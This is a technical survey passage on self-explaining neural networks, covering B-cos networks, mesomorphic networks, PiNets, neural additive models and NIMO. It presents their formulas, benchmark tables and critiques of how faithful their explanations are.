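### Accuracy and the localisation test

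To measure how good such explanations are, Böhle and colleagues have used a grid test since their 2021 paper. They put nine images of different classes together in a 3-by-3 grid and run the network on the whole grid. For each class in it, they calculate

score = positive contributions inside the correct image / all positive contributions

If the contributions to "dog" add up to 8 inside the picture of the dog and 2 elsewhere, the score is 80 percent. Spreading them evenly would give 11 percent. The researchers use 500 grids of images that the network classifies correctly and most confidently. For vision transformers, they use 2-by-2 grids, where an even spread gives 25 percent, and apply the network to one overlapping window at a time.

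The table compares B-cos networks from the 2023 paper with ordinary networks of the same design on ImageNet. Integrated Gradients is a post-hoc method that averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. All the figures are percentages:

| Design | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, B-cos | Localisation, B-cos formula | Integrated Gradients, same B-cos network | Integrated Gradients, ordinary network |
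|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 26.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 92.1 | 50.9 | 23.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6 | 75.6 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 27.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.5 | 77.5 | 69.6 | 31.9 | 23.1 |
| Smallest vision transformer | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.8 | 57.6 | 39.8 |
| Large vision transformer with convolutional first layers | 77.9 | 77.8 | 87.3 | 57.4 | 42.0 |

Standard convolutional networks lost two points of accuracy or less. ConvNeXt-Tiny, whose usual training recipe was tuned for the original design, lost five, and the smallest transformer lost ten. Some of the loss comes from removing biases rather than from the cosine factor. When Böhle and colleagues trained the convolutional networks without biases but otherwise as usual, most did slightly worse than their B-cos versions. Someone choosing a network would still compare the B-cos version with the best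 ordinary one. In 2022 the researchers also found that the new units increased training and running time by up to 60 percent.

The localisation scores are very high, but the test is undemanding. It checks whether the evidence for "dog" comes from the picture of the dog rather than one of the other eight pictures. An explanation that highlighted the grass behind the dog would get a perfect score. So would one that highlighted a watermark, and the 2022 paper reports that several units in a B-cos network responded to watermarks. The score ignores negative contributions, and it doesn't test explanations of mistakes, because the researchers choose images that the network classifies with high confidence.

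The test also assumes that the network takes its evidence from the right place. If something in the picture of a cat raises the output for "dog", a faithful explanation has to include it and will score lower. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge this. When they counted only the pixels with the largest contributions, the scores rose further, so the misplaced contributions were mostly small.

A pixel-removal test in the 2021 paper comes closer to measuring what a network relies on. The researchers deleted pixels, starting with those with the lowest contributions according to the alignment network's own formula, and tracked the probability of the correct class. The pixels that the formula ranked lowest seemed to be among the least relevant. However, deleting pixels creates unnatural images, and the researchers began with the unimportant ones partly because deleting the important ones first distorts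 the relevant parts of the image more.

### Does alignment make the formula more informative?

Böhle and colleagues accept that a ReLU network also has an exact linear formula for each input, but they claim that alignment makes theirs easier to interpret. The best evidence is an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which they changed only B. Each neuron in this network consists of two B-cos units and passes on the larger output, so with B = 1 the network is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network. As B rose from 1 to 2.5, localisation improved significantly and the coefficients looked more like horses and cars, while accuracy fell from 93.5 to 92.4 percent. The improvement must therefore come from the cosine factor.

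In a ReLU network, a feature's coefficient gives the effect of a small enough change in that feature, but in a B-cos network it shows how the feature fits the pattern that the network matched. In the example above, the unit with weights (1, 0) has a coefficient of zero on the second feature, yet raising that feature from 4 to 5 turns the input away from the weights and lowers the output from 1.8 to 1.54. A reader who treats a B-cos coefficient as the effect of changing the feature can be wrong even about the direction.

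Multiplying the gradient by the input also reproduces the output exactly, so exactness is no reason to prefer the B-cos coefficients. For the same unit at (3, 4), the gradient is (0.984, −0.288), and multiplying it by the input gives 2.95 − 1.15 = 1.8, the unit's output. The same is true of any network built only from these units. Böhle and colleagues included the product of gradient and input among the post-hoc methods they tested on B-cos networks in 2022, and it localised less well than their own formula. Their preference for their own coefficients therefore has to rest on such tests and on how the pictures look. That may be enough for a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan resembled a tumour, but it is not enough for a loan applicant who wants to know what to change.

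### Converting trained networks

Training a large network from scratch is expensive, so Arya and colleagues worked out how to convert an existing one. Much of the conversion only rewrites the network. For instance, ordinary networks expect three colour channels, from which the software has subtracted the average and divided by the spread. After this step, the complement of a colour value s is simply −s. Arya and colleagues halve each weight v in the first layer and give the complement the negative half:

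(v/2) × s + (−v/2) × (−s) = v × s

The converted layer takes six channels and gives the same output as before. Arya and colleagues keep the ReLUs, which are compatible with the linear formula, and leave the weights at their original lengths. At this stage the network still makes the same predictions, and its coefficients are still hard to interpret. The researchers then remove the biases, raise B from 1 to 2 and continue training.

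After one pass through the training data, the explanations already looked similar to those of B-cos networks trained from scratch. Converting a DenseNet-121 was 4.7 times as fast as training a B-cos version from scratch to the same accuracy, and converting a small vision transformer was 9 times as fast. These figures leave out the training of the original network, which has already been done for publicly available models. The researchers also converted CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, and report that it remained competitive at classifying images without being trained for that task.

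*COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) uses a B-cos network to link a decision to the training data. It picks out the features most typical of the likely class, finds the training images closest to the new image on each of these features, and takes a vote among the labels of those images. The B-cos formula shows where each feature appears in both images. Fritz, a coauthor, also worked on the original B-cos networks.

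### Language models

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, converted BERT, a language model from 2018, and two related models into text classifiers. They removed the biases, set B to 1.5 and trained each model to adapt to these changes and to classify text at the same time. A word's contribution is the sum over all entries in its embedding. Accuracy fell by about one point on news topics and hate speech, and from 94.1 to 89.9 percent on film reviews.

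They tested the explanations by masking the words with the highest contributions and measuring the average fall, in percentage points, in the probability of the predicted class. They also adapted the grid test to text by joining passages from different classes and measuring how much of the positive contribution to each class came from the right passage. Higher is better on both tests. The table compares the B-cos formula with the best post-hoc method on ordinary BERT:

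| Task | Masking, B-cos | Masking, best post-hoc | Joined passages, B-cos | Joined passages, best post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 64.2 | 52.2 | 87.9 | 84.5 |
| Film reviews | 75.3 | 58.3 | 70.3 | 71.3 |
| Hate speech | 59.7 | 44.9 | 77.6 | 67.2 |

Wang and colleagues describe the B-cos explanations as consistently more faithful, although a post-hoc method did slightly better on joined film reviews. The masking scores depend on the network as well as the explanation. LIME scored 45.0 on ordinary BERT for news topics and 58.0 on B-cos BERT, so some of the lead is probably due to the B-cos model reacting more strongly to missing words. On film reviews, the B-cos formula was at least nine times as fast as the post-hoc methods that Wang's team timed and needed about an eighth of the memory.

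Raising B increases alignment, but the masking score for hate speech peaked at about B = 1.5. At higher values, only a few words had contributions far from zero, and the ranking of the others became unreliable. Raising B, which was meant to make the model easier to explain, also strengthened a bias in the classifier. Among test posts containing the word "black", 49 percent have a positive label. Ordinary BERT gave a positive label to 53 percent of them, and the B-cos model to 57 percent at B = 1.5 and 74 percent at B = 2.5. Wang and colleagues note that the explanations make such a bias easier to notice.

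### Image generators and graph networks

Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture that fits a text prompt remains. In *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the main network of Stable Diffusion with B-cos units to find out how much each word of the prompt contributes to the picture. They trained it on 100,000 captioned images of bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins, at a resolution of 64 by 64 pixels. It produced worse pictures than comparable models.

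The linear formula is no longer complete here because it covers only the words of the prompt. The network also receives the noisy image and the time step, which act like biases in the formula. Bernold and colleagues checked how much was missing by rebuilding one picture from the words' contributions alone. The result was too dark, but after they rescaled its colours, the mean squared error between it and the original picture was 0.0045.

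They also give each word a relevance score, its share of the total contribution. "Flamingo" averaged 27.8 percent and "a" 3.0 percent. In one picture that should have contained a shark but didn't, "shark" scored 0.18 percent, which suggests that the score could help detect missing objects. But the score adds a word's contributions over all pixels and six colour channels, and a colour and its complement always add to one. A word that turned a white hat black would add to three channels what it took from the other three, so its score could be close to zero.

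*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026), which shares no authors with the earlier B-cos papers, applies the units to graphs, such as molecules of atoms joined by bonds. In this network, each node repeatedly updates its features using the sum of its neighbours' features. A sum is already linear, so the whole network still reduces to one formula, with a contribution for every feature of every node. Combining neighbours by averaging or attention would need further work.

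The effect on accuracy varied. On two sets of real molecules, the F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.72 and from 0.79 to 0.73. On handwritten digits turned into graphs, the B-cos network scored 0.93, while the ordinary network scored 0.86 in one of the paper's tables and about 0.90 in another.

For three datasets, Groß and colleagues knew which nodes determine the class. In one, they attached a ring with two halogen atoms to various molecules, and the class depended on which halogen was used and where the two atoms sat on the ring. To score an explanation, they took as many of its highest-scoring nodes as there were correct ones, then divided the number of nodes in both sets by the number in either. Finding four out of five correct nodes gives 4/6, or 0.67. On the rings, the B-cos formula scored 0.96, compared with 0.83 for Integrated Gradients on an ordinary network. On the digits, the scores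 were 0.91 and 0.63. Each B-cos explanation took about a millisecond, compared with 60 to 80 milliseconds for Integrated Gradients.

This is the strongest support for B-cos explanations from outside the original team, but Groß and colleagues state that the test measures plausibility (agreement with a known answer), not faithfulness. For the digits, the "correct" nodes are those that contain ink. A network might recognise a 3 partly by the gaps on its left side, which distinguish it from an 8. An explanation that showed this would be faithful but would score lower.

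## Networks that generate a linear model for each case, from 2023

The linear formula of a B-cos network is the product of the matrices of all its layers. For tabular data, such as loan records, a deep network can instead output the coefficients directly, and a final step multiplies them by the raw features. Richman and Wüthrich (2021) proposed a model of this form in *LocalGLMnet*, β₀ + β(x)·x, where a network computes the coefficients β(x) and the constant β₀ is the same for every case. They point out that the model behaves like a linear one around an input only if the coefficients change smoothly.

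Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, also let the constant vary. They took the word "mesomorphic" from chemistry, where it describes intermediate phases of matter such as liquid crystals, because their networks are both deep and, for any one case, linear.

### From a network to a formula

For each class c, a mesomorphic network outputs a list of coefficients w_c(x) and a constant w_c,0(x). The logit of the class is

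z_c = w_c(x)·x + w_c,0(x)

With the lender's three features and two classes, the network would output eight numbers for each applicant. Kadra and colleagues call it a hypernetwork, meaning a network that generates the parameters of another model. They train it to minimise

Σ_n [loss(y_n, ŷ_n) + λ‖w(x_n)‖₁]

The L1 penalty applies to the generated coefficients, not to the network's own weights, so it favours linear models with only a few large coefficients. Unlike the self-explaining networks of 2018, a mesomorphic network has no learned concepts and no stability penalty.

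The explanation of a prediction is the list of contributions. Kadra and colleagues first rescale the features to have the same mean and variance, so that a reader can compare the contributions. If the mean is zero, an applicant with an exactly average income gets no contribution from income, however large its coefficient. They rank features for a whole dataset by averaging each feature's absolute contribution over all cases. Odour ranked first in a dataset of mushrooms, which is reasonable because odour alone can separate edible mushrooms from poisonous ones with more than 98.5 percent accuracy.

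### Accuracy on 35 datasets

Kadra and colleagues tested the networks on 35 classification datasets, with 690 to 539,383 cases each. After they had tuned the settings of every method, the mesomorphic networks ranked significantly higher than logistic regression and single decision trees. There was no significant difference from an ordinary network of almost the same design, or from CatBoost, a program that combines many decision trees. The AUCs below are for six of the datasets, with default settings:

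| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Ordinary network | CatBoost | Mesomorphic network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jungle chess | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.979 | 0.974 | 0.978 |
| Phoneme | 0.805 | 0.842 | 0.949 | 0.948 | 0.950 |
| Higgs | 0.683 | 0.626 | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.823 |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.903 | 0.752 | 0.915 | 0.930 | 0.915 |
| Credit risk | 0.775 | 0.643 | 0.756 | 0.790 | 0.751 |
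| Guillermo | 0.712 | 0.730 | 0.871 | 0.897 | 0.841 |

On the first three, letting the coefficients vary from case to case improved performance a lot, and the network with a linear last step did almost as well as the ordinary network. It did worse than the ordinary network on Guillermo, which has more than 4,000 features. On the credit data, logistic regression, which uses one formula for everybody, did better than either network.

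The explanations take hardly any time, because the network has to compute the coefficients anyway. For the income data, Kadra and colleagues report 0.02 seconds, compared with 565 seconds for SHAP on the ordinary network.

### Tests of the explanations

Kadra and colleagues tested the explanations on XAI-Bench, a set of artificial datasets for which the true importance of each feature is known. They used five measures on each of three datasets, making 15 comparisons. The mesomorphic network and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP, each came first or tied for first in seven. But five of the network's seven were on the dataset where the true relationship is linear, so a single fixed formula would have been enough. On the other two datasets, the network came first or tied for first in two of the ten comparisons, and Kernel SHAP in five. Two of Kernel SHAP's five were on measures of agreement with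 Shapley values, which Kernel SHAP estimates.

They also checked whether the formula for one case works for its neighbours, using points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. For each point, they took the nearest points from both classes and classified them with the first point's formula:

| Neighbours | Classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 84 |
| 25 | 82 |
| 50 | 78 |
| 100 | 77 |
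| 200 | 77 |

Kadra and colleagues conclude that the formulas are accurate in the neighbourhood of each point. However, in the standard noise-free version of this dataset, one well-placed straight line classifies about 89 percent of all the points correctly. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the formulas' 84 percent, because taking neighbours from both classes favours points near the boundary. But without a fixed line's score on the same neighbours, it is hard to tell whether 84 percent is good. The training loss measures each formula's error only on its own case.

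*ECG-IMN* (Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to electrocardiograms. Each recording has 5,000 measurements from each of 12 leads, so each formula has 60,000 coefficients. The network distinguished heart attacks from normal recordings with an AUC of 0.963, compared with 0.979 for an ordinary network. Thambawita and colleagues describe the explanations as faithful by design because the contributions add up to the output. In June 2026, three of the same researchers and a new colleague reported that the coefficients of mesomorphic networks can be meaningless.

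### Why correct predictions do not determine the coefficients

Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, give an example in which the true formula is linear, y = x₁ + 3x₂. At the point (2, 4), y is 14. The true coefficients, (1, 3), give this value, but so do the coefficients (7, 0), which wrongly suggest that x₂ has no effect. A network could make the same mistake and still predict y perfectly wherever x₁ is not zero, by setting the first coefficient to (x₁ + 3x₂)/x₁ and the second to zero.

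This can't happen in ordinary linear regression, because the same coefficients have to fit every case. For instance, the coefficients (7, 0) give 28 at the point (4, 2), where y is 10. A mesomorphic network can output new coefficients at that point. It has one output to match for each case, and it can adjust the constant and a coefficient for every feature.

Hammer and colleagues argue that the L1 penalty makes matters worse by encouraging the network to put everything into one coefficient. Their own example needs a small correction:

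| Coefficients | Constant | Output at (2, 4) | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| (7, 0) | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| (0, 3.5) | 0 | 14 | 3.5 |
| (0, 0) | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The penalty is lower for the true pair than for (7, 0), but it is lower still for (0, 3.5). In general, the penalty for a given output is lowest when the whole output comes from the feature with the largest absolute value, because that feature needs the smallest coefficient. At (4, 2), the pair with the lowest penalty is therefore (2.5, 0). A reader who compared the two cases would think that only x₂ mattered in the first and only x₁ in the second, although each feature has the same effect at every input.

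The constant works like a feature whose value is always 1. After rescaling, many feature values lie between −1 and 1, and when all of them do, the cheapest formula has no coefficients at all, only a constant. Hammer and colleagues found almost exactly this in an experiment with the function

y = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

plus a little noise. The effect of x₁ here is 1 + x₂, and the effect of x₂ is 1 + x₁. They looked at one test case, with x₁ = −0.095 and x₂ = −0.333:

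| | Truth | Original network | Network with their remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Effect of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Constant | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Mean squared error on all test cases | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

All three formulas give an output of about 0.6 for this case. The original network predicts almost as well as the noise allows, but in its formula neither feature appears to have any effect. Richman and Wüthrich's fixed constant would prevent this failure, though the coefficients could still end up on the wrong feature.

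With a more complex network, the original method avoided the collapse and gave effects of 0.49 and 0.70 for the same case, which are too small but not meaningless. A user can't tell from the predictions whether the collapse has happened.

### Local fidelity regularisation

Hammer and colleagues' remedy is to require each case's formula to predict the network's output at nearby points. For a case x, they pick a neighbour x′ of the same class and a random number α between 0 and 1, and create the point

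x̃ = x + α(x′ − x)

somewhere on the line between the two. They repeat this K times and add a penalty to the training loss:

(1/K) Σ_k (f(x̃_k) − [w₀(x) + w(x)·x̃_k])²

Here f(x̃_k) is the network's actual output at the new point, where it computes a new formula. The expression in square brackets is what the old formula would give at that point.

Suppose that x is (2, 4), the neighbour is (4, 4) and α is 0.5, so the new point is (3, 4). A network that has learned y = x₁ + 3x₂ outputs 15 there. The coefficients (1, 3) also give 15, while (7, 0) gives 21, for a penalty of 36. The pair (0, 3.5), which has the smallest L1 penalty of the three, gives 14, for a penalty of 1. Only (1, 3) with a constant of zero has no penalty whichever direction the new point lies in from x.

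The idea is close to Plumb and colleagues' ExpO, which penalised a network if no linear model fitted it well around an input. Hammer and colleagues instead test the particular formula the network used, so explaining the result requires no separate method.

They first considered a more direct penalty, the squared distance between the coefficients and the gradient of the output:

‖w(x) − ∇f(x)‖²

For the pair (7, 0) in their example, this is 6² + 3² = 45. When the concepts are the raw features, it is the square of the stability penalty that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used in 2018. Ji and colleagues class that penalty as a gradient-based constraint. The squared penalty is less restrictive in a mesomorphic network because the constant can vary, as in the experiment above, where the true constant is 1 − x₁x₂.

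Hammer and colleagues decided against the gradient penalty for two reasons. One is the problem of small ripples, which had also led Plumb and colleagues to prefer a neighbourhood to the gradient at a single point. The other is that training would require computing the gradient of a gradient, which takes a lot of time and memory when there are many features.

But interpolation tests the formula only in directions where the data vary. If all the neighbours of the point (2, 4) also lie on the line x₂ = 2x₁, then x₁ + 3x₂ equals 7x₁ for each of them, and the coefficient pair (7, 0) predicts them all correctly. The gradient penalty would still reject that pair in a network that computes x₁ + 3x₂. When features are strongly correlated, as debt ratio and late payments are in some groups of borrowers, local fidelity therefore can't show which feature the prediction depends on. And because the neighbours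 come from the same class, interpolation mostly tests the formula within that class, whereas a rejected applicant wants to know how to get into the other one.

### How well the remedy works

On XAI-Bench, Hammer and colleagues' main measure was scaled infidelity, which is roughly the squared error of the coefficients when a reader uses them to predict the effect of small changes. Zero is perfect. LIME and SHAP explain an ordinary network of the same type:

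| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Original mesomorphic network | With local fidelity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Non-linear | 0.43 | 1.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Piecewise | 3.20 | 4.38 | 3.95 | 0.13 |

The improvement on the piecewise data, whose true function has steps, is very large. But the measure is close to the quantity that the penalty reduces during training, which gives the remedied network an advantage over methods designed for other purposes. On measures that use only the ranking of the features, the methods scored about the same, except on the piecewise data, where the correlation with Shapley values rose from 0.34 to 0.81.

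The results also depend on the type of network. With three other types, the penalty lowered the piecewise score from 4.47 to 3.45, from 19.11 to 3.61 and from 3.12 to 2.34. The remaining errors are too large to support Hammer and colleagues' statement that the penalty guarantees faithful explanations.

They then compared AUCs on seven real datasets, chosen because standard methods find them difficult:

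| Dataset | Logistic regression | CatBoost | Original mesomorphic network | With local fidelity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.784 | 0.800 | 0.794 | 0.784 |
| Software defects | 0.782 | 0.772 | 0.749 | 0.783 |
| Blood donation | 0.734 | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.717 |
| Credit card approval | 0.915 | 0.937 | 0.918 | 0.932 |
| Christine | 0.787 | 0.818 | 0.787 | 0.752 |
| Jasmine | 0.825 | 0.849 | 0.816 | 0.855 |
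| Fabert | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Average | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.808 | 0.818 |

The penalty raised the AUC on five of the seven datasets, so making the coefficients more reliable did not generally reduce accuracy. It did worst on Christine, which has 1,636 features, and Hammer and colleagues report that a weaker penalty would have done better there. However, plain logistic regression had a slightly higher average AUC than either mesomorphic network. A lender with data like these could use one fixed formula and avoid the problem. The case for generated formulas rests on datasets such as jungle chess, where a fixed formula does much worse.

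The penalty favours simplicity because it is zero for a network that outputs the same formula for every case. This may explain why it helped on small datasets, where a flexible network easily overfits.

### PiNets and the second look

For images, the wrong coefficients are easier to notice, because people can see whether they cover the right object. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, designed networks called PiNets (pointwise-interpretable networks) for such data. An encoder turns the image x into internal features, and a decoder turns those into a map π(x) with one coefficient per pixel. The network then takes what they call a second look at the image, multiplying each coefficient by its pixel, and adds up the results:

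ŷ = a + b² Σ π(x)·z

Here z is the list of pixel values, and a and b are the same numbers for every image. In general, z can be any set of readable features, even ones from a different source than x, as in Al-Shedivat and colleagues' networks.

Lobet and Chiaromonte say that an explanation has "explanatory alignment" if it is used to construct the prediction, rather than produced afterwards to justify it. This is unrelated to the alignment of weights and inputs in B-cos networks. The attributions must be part of the model, one simple operation must turn them into the prediction, and the features must be interpretable. By this standard, the learned concepts of 2018 fail because a reader has to guess what they mean, and B-cos networks fail because their formula can be obtained only by combining all the layers.

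Alignment is one of four criteria they propose, which they illustrate with a picture of a cat beside a litter box:

- A meaningful explanation highlights what is relevant, here the cat.
- An aligned explanation directly underlies the prediction.
- A robust explanation does not depend on context, so it stays the same if someone removes the litter box.
- A sufficient explanation contains enough for the network to make the same prediction from the highlighted parts alone.

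To test these, Lobet and Chiaromonte generated images of squares, circles and triangles and trained networks to detect whether an image contained a triangle. They knew where the triangles were, so they could score each map by multiplying the share of triangle pixels it highlights by the share of other pixels it leaves dark. A map that gives every pixel the same value p scores p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

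One variant had a very simple decoder that ignored how pixels are arranged. It classified the images accurately, and its coefficients produced every prediction exactly, but its maps scored close to chance. Lobet and Chiaromonte think the encoder had already determined the class and the decoder only passed it on, in coefficients that happened to add up to the right total. Accuracy on the shapes did not reveal this problem, whereas leaving out the decoder in the electrocardiogram study had reduced the AUC to about 0.51.

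The standard PiNets have a decoder that builds up the map gradually from neighbouring areas, and their maps did highlight the triangles. Without further adjustment, they scored considerably higher than Grad-CAM, a common post-hoc method for heat maps. When the researchers chose the best cutoff for each method using the known answers, PiNets only matched Grad-CAM with additional measures. One was to average ten PiNets, which gives another linear formula. Another was to run the network again on the highlighted parts of the image and penalise any change in the map:

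‖π(x) − π(π(x)·z)‖

Showing the network the correct map for just 25 of its 800 training images worked best, with almost perfect scores.

Lobet and Chiaromonte also trained a PiNet on satellite images, using only the number of flooded pixels in each image as its label. Its maps included 80 percent of the water, compared with 90 percent for a network trained on hand-drawn flood maps. Many different maps have the same number of flooded pixels, so the count alone doesn't determine where the water is. The decoder and a pretrained encoder must have made the correct maps easier to learn than the others.

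This PiNet added up the map without multiplying its coefficients by pixel values. On the shapes, it gave very similar results to the version with the multiplication. The quality of the maps therefore seems to come from the decoder, not from a linear formula over the pixels.

### Is an explanation good because it constructs the prediction?

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case of an explanation that constructs the prediction and explains nothing. The paper studies methods in which one network selects the important pixels of an image and a second network classifies the image from those pixels alone. When the two were trained together on handwritten digits, they reached 96 percent accuracy from a single pixel. The value of one pixel can't contain that much information about a digit. The first network had recognised the digit and encoded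 it in the position of the pixel it selected. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* formally defines such cases, in which an explanation predicts better than the values it displays should allow.

A mesomorphic network can do something similar by computing the answer first and then outputting any coefficients that produce it. Local fidelity makes this harder, because the coefficients must also produce the right answers for nearby cases. But Jethani and colleagues describe a problem that local fidelity doesn't solve. In patients with chest pain, heart scans may be the best guide to the risk of death if the level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if it is normal. An explanation that lists only the scan omits the troponin test, even though its result is the reason the scan was useful.

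Suppose the lender's network scores applicants by late payments if their income is below 50 and by debt ratio otherwise. For an applicant with an income of 60, the formula has a coefficient on debt ratio and none on income. Its coefficients equal the gradient, and it is exact for all neighbours with incomes above 50, so it would satisfy both the gradient penalty and the local fidelity penalty. Yet the applicant would not learn from it that income determined which rule applied. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, acknowledge the same gap in their method, which fits a formula to similar cases instead of generating one.

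Lobet and Chiaromonte regard alignment as necessary but not sufficient for trust. Whether it is necessary depends on what the reader wants to know. On the linear XAI-Bench data, LIME's coefficients for an ordinary network had a scaled infidelity of 0.00, although they played no part in the network's predictions. One of the original mesomorphic networks scored 0.96 with the coefficients it used to make its predictions. On these data, LIME better served someone who wanted to know what changing a feature would do, but an auditor who has to reproduce a decision exactly would need the mesomorphic network's formula.

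A linear classifier's coefficients produce the decision, show how changing an input would affect it, and stay the same for every applicant. With local fidelity, the coefficients generated for one applicant also show the effect of a change to some extent, but the next applicant still gets a different formula. *NIMO* (2025) therefore keeps one set of coefficients for everybody and uses a network only to correct them.

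## Linear models with a part shared by every case, from 2025

A mesomorphic network gives each applicant a separate formula, but different formulas can produce the same correct predictions. If part of the model is the same for everyone, what a lender learns from that part can also apply to the next applicant. Like NIMO, the newer TICL³ starts from one linear formula for the whole dataset and corrects it for each case. An older design uses the same model for every case and lets each feature's effect follow a curve instead of a straight line.

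### Neural additive models

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, gave every feature its own small network and added up the outputs:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

In a linear classifier, each f would be a coefficient times a value, so its graph would be a straight line. Here the graph can curve, so the first late payment might add a lot to an applicant's score and the sixth almost nothing. Late payments add the same amount to the score of every applicant who has the same number of them, so one graph per feature describes the model exactly.

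An input's real effect on the outcome sometimes jumps, and ordinary ReLU networks tended to smooth over the jumps. Agarwal and colleagues therefore designed units that multiply the input by e^w instead of the learned weight w, so a weight of 4 gives a slope of about 55. In their model of California house prices, the curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles.

On the COMPAS criminal-justice records, the curve for race gave Black defendants a higher predicted risk than white or Asian defendants. A developer can remove race's direct contribution by setting its curve to zero. Each curve averages zero over the training data, so this doesn't shift the average prediction. Agarwal and colleagues advise against leaving race out from the start, because the model could then learn its effect through correlated features, which would be harder to correct.

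For the house prices, the typical error was 0.728 for linear regression, 0.562 for the additive model and 0.492 for an unrestricted network. The additive model's curves alone closed 70 percent of the gap between linear regression and the unrestricted network. For credit scores, they closed 84 percent.

An additive model sums a separate curve for each feature, so it can't represent interactions, such as late payments mattering less at high incomes. Agarwal and colleagues note that it would be easy to add terms for pairs of features, as some tree-based additive models do for up to ten pairs, but they warn that interactions might make the model harder to read.

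### NIMO's coefficients

In *NIMO*, Xu, Negri and Roth keep the straight lines and add the interactions. They first rescale every feature to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The model is

f(x) = β₀ + Σ_j x_j β_j (1 + g_j(x₋ⱼ))

where x₋ⱼ is the list of features without feature j, and g_j is a correction that a neural network computes from that list. Suppose the global coefficient on late payments is 0.6 and its correction is −0.5 × income. An applicant with an average income gets a coefficient of 0.6, and one whose income is a standard deviation above average gets 0.3.

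Two constraints preserve the usual meaning of β_j. The correction for a feature can't depend on that feature, and it must be zero when all the other features are at their means. The researchers enforce the second constraint by subtracting the network's output at zero. For someone who is average on every other feature, raising feature j by one unit therefore changes the output by exactly β_j, as in an ordinary linear model.

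These constraints settle the global coefficients, because each β_j has to equal the slope of f at the mean. They don't settle the coefficients for individual cases. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ fits NIMO's form in two ways:

x₁(1 + x₂) + x₂ or x₁ + x₂(1 + x₁)

At the point (2, 3), both give 11, but the coefficients are (4, 1) in one version and (1, 3) in the other.

An individual coefficient also doesn't give the full effect of changing a feature. In the lender's example, a higher income lowers the coefficient on late payments. For an applicant whose late payments are two standard deviations above average, this change lowers the score by 0.6 for each standard deviation that income rises, in addition to the effect of income's own coefficient.

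The global coefficient may also describe very few cases. In one of the researchers' artificial examples, the coefficient on the first feature is 3 × (1 + tanh(10x₂)), where tanh rises from −1 to 1. The coefficient equals 3 when x₂ is at its mean, and NIMO finds this value correctly. But tanh changes so fast near the mean that the coefficient is close to 0 for nearly half the cases and close to 6 for nearly as many. It lies between 1.5 and 4.5 for only about 3 percent of cases.

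### Fitting the two parts

The best coefficients depend on the corrections, and the best corrections depend on the coefficients. Xu and colleagues avoid adjusting both by gradient descent. For any fixed network, NIMO is a linear regression on the rescaled features x_j(1 + g_j), so with an L2 penalty the best coefficients have an explicit formula:

β̂ = (BᵀB + λI)⁻¹ Bᵀy

Here B is the table of rescaled features and y is the list of true values. The researchers put this formula into the loss and train only the network by gradient descent. An L1 penalty has no such formula, so they replace that penalty with a separate L2 penalty for each coefficient and adjust the strengths during training, which leads to the same solution. For yes-or-no outcomes, they approximate the logistic loss at each step by a weighted least-squares problem.

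One network computes all the corrections. Its input includes a code for the feature whose correction it has to compute.

### Recovering known coefficients

Xu and colleagues generated data from three functions with known coefficients and trained each method on 200 cases. The table gives mean squared errors on test data. LassoNet is a network that can use a feature only if the feature's linear coefficient is not zero.

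| Method | 5 features | 10 features | 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with L1 penalty | 3.164 | 3.340 | 13.122 |
| Ordinary network | 1.109 | 1.482 | 13.718 |
| Neural additive model | 3.427 | 5.126 | 16.543 |
| Mesomorphic network | 0.137 | 1.188 | 6.308 |
| LassoNet | 0.078 | 2.612 | 1.738 |
| NIMO | 0.024 | 0.197 | 0.380 |

NIMO had a large advantage because the three functions have exactly its form, with corrections that vanish at the mean. It recovered the true coefficients, including the zeros. Linear regression also recovered the nonzero coefficients, but it gave weight to features whose true coefficient was zero.

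In NIMO, a feature with a zero coefficient can still affect the prediction. In the ten-feature task, the fourth feature has a true coefficient of zero but changes the coefficients of the first and third. To find such features, a reader has to check which inputs the correction network uses. Xu and colleagues penalise the weights in that network's first layer so that it uses few inputs.

For classification, they compared only the signs of the coefficients and which were zero, because they consider it impossible to recover the sizes from yes-or-no labels. NIMO generally selected the right features and signs, while logistic regression had trouble with both. With 50 features, NIMO also selected some irrelevant ones, and its accuracy was 84 percent, compared with 90 percent for LassoNet.

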